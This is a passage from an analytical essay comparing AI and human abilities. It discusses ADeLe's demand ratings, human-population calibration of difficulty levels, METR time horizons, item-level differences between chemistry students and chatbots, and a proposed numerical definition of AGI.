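If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which new questions a system will fail. Suppose a system's four abilities are rated 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail the question because its second ability is too low, however high its third is.

To make their forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models, using the ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a forecast ranks a question the system got right above one it got wrong. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In the preprint, the average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model trained to forecast from the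 text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and much further on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to measure something that carries over from one test to another.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* version, reports about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting the success of models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the preprint, GPT-4o answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71 per cent accurate, which is a fairer baseline for the method than 50 per cent.

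The profiles also support treating abilities separately. Larger models knew more, while models trained to reason step by step improved most at logic and at picking out relevant information. More surprisingly, they also improved most at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested this. Small reasoning models could therefore be ahead of a large ordinary model on some abilities and behind it on others. The ratings explain some of the disagreement over whether AI can reason. According to Microsoft, one model can score above 90 per cent on a "reasoning" benchmark with low demands and below 15 per cent on a harder one.

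These forecasts are all about AI systems, so they are good evidence that the levels track what is hard for language models, but no evidence that the levels track what is hard for people.

### What share of people can do it

To say that a system exceeds humans at an ability, one also has to know where humans stand on the scale. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to attach ADeLe's levels to the whole population of the world. They define the level of a question as

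$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

where *p* is the share of people who would answer it correctly and *B* is the base of the scale. Each step up divides the share of successful people by *B*. A question that everyone can answer has a level of 0.

| Level | People who succeed if *B* is 10 | People who succeed if *B* is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 27 |
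| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 243 |

About 80,000 people alive today could answer a typical level-5 question if the base is 10, and about 33 million could if the base is 3. Comparing level 5 in reasoning with level 5 in knowledge therefore requires knowing the base for each.

The formula also partly addresses Lewis's argument that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Equal steps in *L* always mean equal proportional changes in the number of people who succeed. But these are units of rarity, and each halving of the number of people who can answer a question need not mean the same increase in the ability required.

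The level of a set of questions also doesn't show how many people a system outperforms. Suppose that only one person in a group of 1,000 solves each of ten questions, and that a system solves five of them. If a different person solved each question, nobody solved more than one, and the system outperforms all 1,000 people. If the same person solved all ten, the system scores below that person. The share of people who solve each question is the same in both cases, so working out how many people the system outperforms requires each person's answers to the whole set.

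### Estimating the world's answers

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues started from five collections of human results and used only questions that need no pictures.

| Source | Questions | People |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 64 in reading, mathematics and science | 15-year-olds in 57 countries |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | 300 in mathematics and science | Pupils in grades 4 and 8 |
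| ICAR | 25 in verbal reasoning and number or letter series | Mostly online volunteers, many of them American students |
| UK Biobank | 13 in reasoning | 168,415 British adults, mostly aged 40 to 69 |
| ReliabilityBench | 401, from arithmetic to science | 189 residents of the US and UK |

They then asked language models to convert each observed success rate into a rate for the whole world. One PISA question gives a formula relating the length of a man's paces to the number he takes per minute, and pupils must work out how fast he walks if each pace is 0.80 metres. Nineteen per cent of the 15-year-olds got it right. In the prompt, they gave the model this figure and a description of the pupils, and asked it to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, health and similar factors. They used five models, including GPT-5 Chat and DeepSeek v3.1, and gave each one 27 rewordings of the prompt.

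The true world rates are unknown, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller problem, giving the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger people or the pupils of one country, and asking for the rate in the full sample. A simple alternative is to use the subgroup's rate, unadjusted, as the estimate.

| Test | Average error, adjusted by a model | Average error, unadjusted | Correlation with true rates, adjusted | Correlation, unadjusted |
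|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3 to 4 points | 7 points | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 9 to 11 points | Not given | 0.76 to 0.83 | Not given |
| TIMSS | 12 to 16 points | 13 points | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.83 |

The adjustment roughly halved the error on ICAR, but on TIMSS it helped little and made the order of the questions less accurate. The TIMSS results also varied by country. The estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but at only 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues take this as a useful measure of cultural distance. It is also a serious problem for a world norm, since most people do not live in English-speaking countries.

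This check was easier than the real task because the subgroup was always part of the full sample, and both had taken the same test under similar conditions. Extrapolating from American students to all of humanity is a much larger step, and the models' estimates of its size varied. On ICAR, DeepSeek's estimates for the world differed from the observed rates by an average of 17 percentage points, and those of xAI's Grok 3 by 34.

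Small errors in the estimated rate also matter more at high levels. If the true rate is 50 per cent and the estimate is 53, the level hardly changes. If the true rate is 1 per cent and the estimate is 4, the same three-point error lowers the level by 0.6 with a base of 10, or by nearly 1.3 with a base of 3. Direct testing can't easily fix this, because at a rate of 1 in 100,000 it would take a million people to get about ten correct answers. The human norm is therefore least reliable at the levels needed to distinguish the best AI systems from the most able people.

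Guessing also distorts the levels of multiple-choice questions. If everyone guesses among four options, a quarter will succeed, which puts the question at only level 0.6 in base 10, however hard it is. All the ICAR and UK Biobank questions are multiple choice, so guessing could make the questions for some abilities seem to get hardly any harder from one rubric level to the next.

### A different base for each ability

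Romero and colleagues used the estimated world rates to check ADeLe's original assumption that the base was 10 for every ability. For each ability, they took the questions that demanded it most, averaged their estimated difficulty at each rubric level, and fitted a line to the averages. When difficulty is in base-10 units, a slope of *m* means the base is $10^m$. For knowledge the slope was 0.71, so the share of people who succeeded fell by a factor of about 5 with each rubric level.

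| Ability | Base | Fit of the line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (length of the task) | 32 | 0.65 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.86 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 0.77 |
| Forming concepts | 3.2 | 0.98 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 0.43 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 0.67 |

For understanding other minds, the line sloped the wrong way, so questions rated harder tended to be easier, probably because there were too few examples. Each line runs through five averages at most, and even an R² of 0.7 is weak evidence with so few points. The main result is still fairly convincing: one step on the rubric means very different things for different abilities, so nobody should compare the raw levels across abilities.

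Romero and colleagues state that once the scales are comparable, current AI stands higher relative to humans in knowledge than in other abilities. This could be true, because their lines imply that at rubric level 4, about 50 times as many people would succeed at a reasoning question as at a knowledge question. A system with an ability of 4 in both would therefore be further ahead of people in knowledge. But the lines also imply that success on a level-4 attention question is about 30 times rarer than on a level-4 knowledge question, so the claim holds only if AI systems score well below their knowledge level on attention. The paper gives no AI scores to check this. The claim is plausible, given how much text these models learn from, but it isn't yet well supported.

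The bases also show how estimates from a language model can mislead. Romero and colleagues attribute the steep rise for volume partly to the trouble that long texts cause for a transformer, the design behind most language models. But the calibration is supposed to measure difficulty for people. If a model's own weaknesses influence its guesses about humans, the calibration will partly measure the model instead. ADeLe has less of this problem, because people checked a sample of its ratings and its forecasts held up when tested.

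A 2026 follow-up compared models with pupils aged 13 and 14 instead of the world population. It used the ability profiles that the ADeLe team had produced for 21 models and the pupils' actual success rates on 183 TIMSS questions. By mid-2024 the best models had passed good pupils, roughly the top fifth, on all seven groups of abilities where a comparison was possible. Later models exceeded level 5 on every group. The pupil in this comparison was imaginary, someone who answers every question that enough real pupils got right and fails all the others. Real pupils are less consistent, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap has had two years to grow and is unlikely to depend on that.

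### Which people, and what counts as a fair test

The world population is an odd standard for some purposes because it includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this could make "human level" easier for AI to reach than a standard based on healthy, educated adults. They reply that the population only sets the units. A unit of length based on the average human foot can be used to measure particular feet, or tables. Similarly, a scale based on the world population can be used to measure engineers or schoolchildren and compare AI systems with them.

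Most human baselines in AI research come from whoever was available. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Kevin Wei and colleagues, which found that studies used small samples of people who were easy to recruit, gave people and models different sets of questions, and reported results without margins of error. These faults can easily determine whether a model appears to outperform people. If 14 out of 20 people answer a question correctly, the true rate in the population they represent could plausibly be from 48 to 85 per cent, so a model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time might do better or worse than that population.

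Even a good sample of people may take the test under conditions that hide what they can do. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone distinguished competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Someone who misspells a word at three in the morning may still know how to spell it. A machine can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested.

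Firestone proposed three conditions for a fair comparison. Researchers should give machines the limits humans have, for example by blurring an image to match what a human eye can resolve. They should also give humans the limits machines have, so if a program must pick from a fixed list of labels, people should pick from the same list. And when a task would suit one side better, they should adapt it for each side, as psychologists do when they test an infant by where it looks instead of what it says.

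The UK Biobank test allows two minutes for 13 questions, or about nine seconds each, so many people presumably run out of time. Their scores are a fair measure of quick reasoning, but they understate what people can work out with more time, so they set too low a norm for a model with no time limit. The limit should stay if the claim is about who answers more questions in two minutes, and be removed if the claim is about who can solve them at all.

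### Human working time

METR's time horizon compares AI systems with people on a single dimension, the time that people need. It resembles ADeLe's rating for volume, which rises with the logarithm of that time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and fitted a curve for each model:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\log h - \log t)}}$$

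Here *t* is how long a task takes people, and *h* is the model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

METR is unusually explicit about its human baseline. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models. That meets much of Firestone's demand for equal conditions. But the professionals have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time.

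Horizons have grown so fast that METR has struggled to find long enough tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

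METR added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

The update also included work that is hard to mark automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a horizon of a week in software can therefore still fall short on a much shorter task that requires judgement. METR expects horizons to differ by several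 orders of magnitude across kinds of work, which is a good reason to report a separate horizon for each kind and not to call any of them the horizon for intelligence.

The human times are also less certain than they appear in the charts. METR averages only successful attempts, so if two programmers finish a task in four hours and three give up, it counts as a four-hour task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the pace of progress is much better established than the current level.

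### Hard for people, hard for machines

Human-anchored scales are most useful if the tasks that people find harder are also harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this for METR's tasks by estimating from the data how a task's difficulty for 26 AI systems depends on the time it takes people. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

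How long a task takes people is also a poor guide to whether a model will succeed at it. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knows only that a job takes a person two hours can predict GPT-5's success rate over many such jobs, but not whether it will succeed at a particular one.

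Romero and colleagues reply to the objection by saying that human and AI errors do correlate when difficulty is measured well, and they cite earlier work on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. Such a correlation is enough to justify comparing averages over many questions. Finding out how closely people and AI systems agree on individual items requires giving both the same test. For now, the support varies by ability. For knowledge, the rubric levels predict AI systems' results and also rise with estimated difficulty for people. For spatial reasoning, the levels barely rise with estimated human difficulty, and for understanding other minds, they fall as it rises, so there is much less support for a claim that AI exceeds most people at either ability.

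## What happens when people and AI systems take the same test

In June 2026, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science presented *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, which compares people's and chatbots' results on the same exams item by item. They treated the chatbots as one group of test-takers and the people as another, and looked for differential item functioning (DIF) between them. As far as they know, nobody had applied DIF methods to chatbots' exam answers before.

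### Two exams and six chatbots

One exam was a chemistry test of 22 multiple-choice items, which 931 high-school students took while preparing for their final exams. The other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people took. Both included pictures and formulas. The six chatbots were an older and a newer model from each company: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. All six are older than Astra.

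The researchers uploaded each exam as a file, asked for a list of final answers, and counted skipped items as wrong. They did this in 20 separate sessions with each chatbot, which gave 120 sets of answers. A chatbot might do better if it took the items one at a time, so the results depend on these conditions as well as on the models.

Zeinfeld and colleagues matched people and chatbots of equal ability by their scores on all the other items in the exam. With the Mantel-Haenszel method, they flagged an item if the result was statistically significant and the odds of success differed by a factor of at least 1.5. With logistic regression, they required a significant result and an increase in R² of at least 0.035. The 0.035 threshold is Jodoin and Gierl's limit for negligible differential item functioning. Zumbo and Thomas's limit of 0.13 would probably have flagged fewer items.

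| Exam | Items | Flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Flagged by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 22 | 17 | 10 |
| University entrance | 40 | 29 | 10 |

Putting the students and the chatbots on one scale would require anchor items without differential item functioning (DIF). Logistic regression leaves 12 such chemistry items, and Mantel-Haenszel leaves only five. These anchors are provisional because the researchers matched students and chatbots on a score that includes the biased items.

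Both methods flag roughly as many items that favour chatbots as items that favour people. This is partly because a chatbot that does better than a student on some items must do worse on others if their total scores are the same. The even split is therefore no evidence that either exam is fair to both groups overall.

### False alarms and reversed signs

Zeinfeld and colleagues ran a placebo test to see how often each method raises a false alarm. They replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people and looked for DIF between them and the remaining people, where there should be none. They repeated this 50 times for each exam. Mantel-Haenszel flagged many items once or twice and a few four or five times. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam in any run, but on the chemistry test it flagged items 5, 9 and 10 in 8 to 11 runs each.

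Those three items hardly distinguish strong students from weak ones. Success on item 10, for example, correlated at only 0.04 with the score on the rest of the test, but test makers usually want at least 0.20. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend logistic regression, restricted to items that reach 0.20. This removes item 5 from the ten chemistry items they had flagged.

They consider Mantel-Haenszel too noisy to use alone, which seems harsh. A test at the 5 per cent level should flag a fair item in two or three runs out of 50, so one or two false alarms are normal. Even if every chemistry item had the worst false-alarm rate, 10 per cent, chance would explain only about two of the 17 flags.

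They also distrusted the Mantel-Haenszel method because it disagreed with logistic regression about which group an item favoured. All 20 items that logistic regression flagged are also on the Mantel-Haenszel list, but each is listed there as favouring the other group. Two unreliable methods would agree on some items by chance, so one of the lists probably has its labels reversed.

The success rates on the chemistry test match the logistic regression list on all ten of its chemistry items, but they contradict the Mantel-Haenszel list. The students did better than the chatbots on eight of the 22 items, and the Mantel-Haenszel list labels exactly those eight as chatbot advantages. It labels item 16 as a chatbot disadvantage, although 92 per cent of the chatbots' answers were right, compared with 43 per cent of the students'.

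This affects one of the paper's conclusions. Students did better on items 6 and 7, but chatbots supposedly had an advantage on them at equal ability. Zeinfeld and colleagues cite this as an example of what DIF analysis can reveal and a simple comparison can't. Such reversals are possible when one group is much weaker overall. The two groups here had similar averages, and the example seems to be a product of the mislabelled list.

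### What the chatbots found hard

Two chemistry experts, one of whom leads the team that analyses Israel's national chemistry exams each year, then examined the items that logistic regression had flagged. They discussed eight items in detail.

| Item | What it required | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Knowing that table salt consists of ions, not atoms | 56% | 86% |
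| 16 | Tracking a solution's concentration through several changes | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | Applying conservation of mass to a whole system, not only the metal in it | 48% | 98% |
| 19 | Working out which substance gains electrons and which loses them | 37% | 80% |
| 6 and 7 | Reading diagrams of particles in a solution | 92% and 97% | 48% and 67% |
| 14 | Converting a volume of gas into a mass | 83% | 46% |
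| 15 | Seeing why equal conditions allow a comparison of gas volumes | 78% | 36% |

Some of the wrong options on these items were based on mistakes that students often make. The chatbots mostly avoided these options, even though they had presumably learned from texts containing the same mistakes. The experts concluded that chatbots do well when a problem has formal rules. They attributed the students' lead on the other four items to diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations.

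The experts' explanation is plausible for diagrams but less convincing for calculations. They credit the chatbots with keeping track of quantities over several stages in item 16, but explain their failures on item 14 by the number of stages. The experts also knew which group each item favoured before they looked for reasons, and they didn't examine any unflagged items. If several of those also had diagrams or long calculations, the explanation would fail. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they need to compare the flagged items with unflagged ones.

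The flagged items also don't include every difference. Neither method flagged item 20, which had one of the largest gaps in the test: the chatbots were right every time and the students 55 per cent of the time. The software may have been unable to handle a group that never fails, because that group's odds of success are infinite.

### Similar averages, different items

The students answered 71 per cent of the chemistry items correctly on average, and the chatbots 76 per cent. Despite the similar totals, the items that were hard for the students were not the ones that were hard for the chatbots. Zeinfeld and colleagues do not give a correlation between the two sets of success rates, but the correlation calculated from their published figures for the 22 items is −0.07, which is close to zero. With so few items, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.36, so modest agreement is possible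 but strong agreement is unlikely.

When the correlation is that low, the mix of items can easily determine which group scores higher. If the test had included twice as many items like 6, 7, 14 and 15, with the same success rates, the students would have averaged 74 per cent and the chatbots 72. All four items are legitimate chemistry, and nothing about the subject determines whether a test should have four such items or eight.

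The mix of item types usually matters less when comparing two groups of people. A class that does better than another on an exam tends to do better on most of its items, so adding a few more items of one type rarely changes which class is ahead.

### Twenty subjects or one

Zeinfeld and colleagues describe their 20 sessions with each chatbot as 20 "artificial students", and Sühr's group treated 100 runs of GPT-4 as 100 people. Both groups count chance variation in one model's answers as differences between individuals, which affects all the statistics above.

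Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several members of each household. If there are *n* answers in clusters of *m*, and answers within a cluster correlate at $\rho$, the sample is worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. The Weizmann study had 120 sets of answers in clusters of 20. If the sessions with one chatbot correlated at 0.8 on some item, the formula gives 120 divided by 16.2, or about seven. At a true success rate of 70 per cent, a sample of 120 independent test-takers would usually come within 8 points of the truth, but a sample of seven could easily be 30 points off.

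The placebo test could not detect this problem, because each set of answers it used in place of a chatbot's came from a different person. Picking six students at random and copying each one's answers 20 times would imitate the chatbots more closely. On an item that 70 per cent of students get right, all six will succeed about 12 per cent of the time, and no more than two will succeed about 7 per cent of the time. After copying, the first case looks like 120 people with a perfect record, and the second like 120 people with a success rate of a third or less. Either difference from the 70 per cent rate would be highly significant on standard tests. Matching on ability would remove some of these false alarms, but probably not most of them.

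The chatbots' scores show signs of clustering, with one peak for the three older models and another for the three newer ones. Several items also have success rates close to 50 per cent, as would happen if the newer chatbots nearly always succeeded and the older ones nearly always failed. In that case, the rate would not describe either group. Zeinfeld and colleagues checked their method on the older models alone, which avoids mixing the two groups but leaves only three models.

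The number of subjects depends on the claim. If the claim is about GPT-4o on this exam, there is one subject, and 20 sessions are a good way to measure its success rate, much like testing one person 20 times if the person could forget each test. A claim about chatbots in general has at most six subjects, and arguably three, since models from one company share much of their design and training.

Repeated runs can also be too similar to analyse. In *Nonhuman Intelligence*, the blogger Cremieux describes an informal attempt to test measurement invariance with 26 matrix puzzles, in which the test-taker finds the missing figure in a grid of shapes. A single factor fitted people's scores very well (CFI = 0.998, RMSEA = 0.036). Cremieux then gave the puzzles, described in words, to Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, 50 times. Its answers were almost the same every time, so there was too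 little variation to estimate factor loadings, and Cremieux could not test invariance.

Cremieux could still compare which items people and Claude found hard. Groups of people with different amounts of training in such puzzles found the same items hard, but Claude's successes had essentially no relation to theirs. To check whether the written descriptions were responsible, Cremieux gave them to 36 people on Discord. Their results correlated with the other people's, but hardly at all with Claude's (−0.08). This is only suggestive, because Claude's 50 runs were nearly identical and so amount to one test-taker, and one person's answers match the difficulty of 26 items much less closely than a group's average does.

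The obvious remedy is to use many models and count each once. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), a statistical paper on factor models with missing data, analyses the answers of 5,055 language models to 858 benchmark items. The sample has plenty of variation, and three factors remained stable across random splits of the data: quantitative reasoning, practical common sense and resistance to common misconceptions. But each factor corresponds closely to one benchmark, so the factors may partly reflect the benchmarks' formats. The analysis also used a rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated, so it couldn't have revealed a general factor above the three.

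A sample of 5,055 models may contain far fewer independent subjects, since many may be near-copies of others, like many of the models on the leaderboard that Ilić and Gignac used. No matter how many models researchers collect, they can't test for invariance between models and people until people answer the same items.

### Questionnaires and human factors

Personality tests have repeatedly failed checks of this kind. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises work by Dorner and colleagues, who gave three models a Big Five questionnaire. The human factor model fitted the answers very badly, even where the items for a trait agreed with one another well enough to pass a simpler check. Sühr and colleagues could not recover the five factors from models' answers to another Big Five questionnaire. In *Personality Without Persons*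 (2026), four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, and differences between models accounted for 3 per cent of the variance in scores. *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025) reports that none of six models reproduced the four styles of humour that another questionnaire distinguishes in people. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the questionnaires or the models are responsible for such failures.

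AI answers can also show a human-looking factor structure by chance. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 37 models answered workplace surveys in the role of human respondents. On a 17-item scale of engagement at work, the match between the models' factors and the human ones averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect, but random data with the same structure of items and factors scored 0.76. Ten of the 37 models failed to beat chance, in some cases because the analysis didn't converge. On a scale of work performance, however, the match was genuine. Any study that reports a human factor structure in AI answers therefore needs a comparison with chance.

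### Whether people and AI find the same items hard

The near-zero correlation on the chemistry test seems to conflict with other evidence. ADeLe's ratings of what a question demands predict AI failures quite well, and the earlier work on addition and anagrams found that people and models tend to have trouble with the same problems. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from ADeLe's) reviews several direct comparisons on school exams, and the results vary widely.

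The best match in their review comes from a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, in which the difficulty of the items for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot, correlated at 0.83 with their difficulty for people. The difficulty values were still wrong by about 1.9 units, although the items ranged only from −2 to 2. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 items, ten models made the items look easier than they were for the pupils. Strong models reach the 95th to 99th percentile of American pupils in mathematics and reading.

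These results are failures for test makers who hope to try out new exams on AI systems before giving them to pupils, but some of them are compatible with comparing abilities. If every item is easier for a model by the same amount, the model is more able, and a common scale can represent that. The Brazilian result could be a shift of this kind. A low correlation between how hard the items are for people and for a model is a problem for the comparison, because no single value for the model's ability can then account for its successes and failures.

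Säuberli and colleagues (2025) found a weaker match between people and 18 open models on multiple-choice tests of reading, American history and economics. The match was closest in reading but not very strong overall. Zhou, Liu and colleagues reported that the models' answers resembled one another's more than they resembled people's. This could mean that language models share a pattern of difficulty that differs from people's.

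Zhou, Liu and colleagues also used 15 items on subtracting fractions that 536 middle-school students had answered. They asked eight versions of language models to predict a typical student's answers. Gemini 3.0 Flash's predictions, made in its reasoning mode, gave an order of difficulty that correlated at only 0.24 with the students'. They then gave the model a profile for each imaginary student, listing which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, the student had mastered. The correlation rose to 0.86 with randomly chosen profiles and to 0.90 with profiles in the same proportions as among the real students.

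This was the largest improvement among the eight. It shows that the model can predict which items a student without a certain skill would fail, but not that the model finds those items hard. A good teacher can predict which fractions will confuse a class without being confused by them. Imitation is therefore weak evidence about whether people and machines belong on one scale, and the high correlations that researchers get by assigning roles to a model should not count as evidence that they do.

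Models are often poor at imitating weak performers when they have no detailed profiles to work from. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development* (2026), people rating their own computer skills chose the lowest category in 21.5 per cent of their answers, but simulated people did so in only 0.18 per cent. Models can also exaggerate the patterns they reproduce. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, researchers gave 14 models the answers of 272 people on one psychological scale and asked the models to predict the same people's answers on six others. The predictions had the right pattern of correlations, but these were too strong.

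### How much depends on the choice of items

The results may conflict partly because of how widely the items differ in difficulty. ADeLe's questions range from trivial to extremely hard. Long division is harder than adding 2 and 3 for almost any test-taker, human or machine. Items within a single exam differ less in difficulty, so the peculiarities of each item matter more.

Statisticians have a formula for this effect. If two quantities correlate at *r* in a wide range of cases, and one then selects a narrower range in which the first quantity has only a fraction *u* of its original standard deviation, the new correlation is

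$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

A narrow range of difficulty can weaken the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI. If the correlation were 0.8 across all school and university mathematics, it would be 0.32 in an exam whose items varied only a quarter as much in difficulty for people. The interval for the chemistry test extends to 0.36, so a narrow range could just about explain that result, but not very well, because the students' success rates ranged from 37 to 97 per cent.

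A test can also be too easy to show which questions are harder for a model. *Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures* (2026) examined garden-path sentences, which readers misinterpret at first, such as "The old man the boats", where "man" is the verb. GPT-5 answered 46.8 per cent of questions correctly on garden-path sentences and 93.7 per cent on other structures. The order of difficulty across structures was closer to the human order in larger models. People did worse on a difficult structure than on a plain version of the same sentence, and so did models, except those weak enough to fail on both or strong enough to succeed on both.

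The same thing may have happened with fractions. When a model gets nearly every item right, researchers have only a few errors from which to estimate which items are harder for it, and those errors may be accidents. On the chemistry test, most of the errors probably came from the three older chatbots, so the correlation of −0.07 mostly reflects models from 2024. Current models would make fewer errors on the same items, so researchers would need harder items to find out whether the pattern has changed.

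Whether the same items are hard for people and models probably also depends on what makes them hard. Garden-path sentences are hard because of their structure, which readers and language models both have to work out from the words. An item built around a common misconception is hard for students who hold it but will be easy for a model that doesn't. A diagram that a student can read at a glance may be hard for a chatbot because of how it processes images. People and models should therefore have more of their hard items in common on a reading test than on a chemistry test with diagrams and many questions that target misconceptions.

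The chemistry data give some idea of how much a few items can matter. Across all 22 items, the correlation between the students' and the chatbots' success rates is −0.07. It rises to 0.18 without items 6, 7, 14 and 15, and to 0.38 without all eight items that the experts discussed, which means students and chatbots agreed moderately well about which of the remaining items were hard. On the eight items alone, they strongly disagreed. These are again calculations from the published success rates, and the correlation was bound to rise, because the researchers had picked out those eight items for the disagreement between students and chatbots.

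*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compares 267 first-year physics students with versions of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on 21 items about how motion looks to different observers. Here too, the differences were concentrated in a few items, in this case five. The models also differed from one another on those five, so averaging their results into a single "AI" success rate would hide part of the disagreement.

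The physics test was new, so AI systems were less likely to have seen its questions during training. Zeinfeld and colleagues warn that the newer chatbots may have seen the items on their exam, and remembering an answer is a different ability from working it out. Remembering answers can also change what a test measures in people. Cremieux describes a study by Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad of students who took a medical admission exam twice. The students' first scores correlated with intelligence and predicted their grades over three years, while their second scores depended much more on memory and did not predict their grades.

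## Uneven abilities and the definitions of AGI

If people and machines find different questions hard, a machine can be far ahead of people on one ability and far behind on another. Anyone who defines AGI by comparison with people must then decide how much a weakness counts against a strength. The best-known attempt to do this with numbers came in October 2025 from a large group that included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the critic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a leading proponent of Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory.

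### Ten domains with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, each worth a tenth of the total "AGI score". It splits each ability into small tasks adapted from human tests, such as supplying the missing letter in "do_r", saying which of two notes is higher, or recalling the plot of a story from the day before. Anyone can mark a system on these tasks by hand. A system with full marks on all ten abilities scores 100 per cent and counts as AGI.

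| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

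Both models scored zero for storing memories because they could not learn anything lasting from their conversations. They also got none of the four points for retrieving facts without making any up.

Much stronger models have since replaced both systems, but the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition gives scores only for these two.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain that full marks represent someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree requires. A total of 57 per cent therefore doesn't mean 57 per cent of a typical graduate's ability. The tasks include calculus, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, so a graduate would probably lose some points too.

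### What the list and the weights assume

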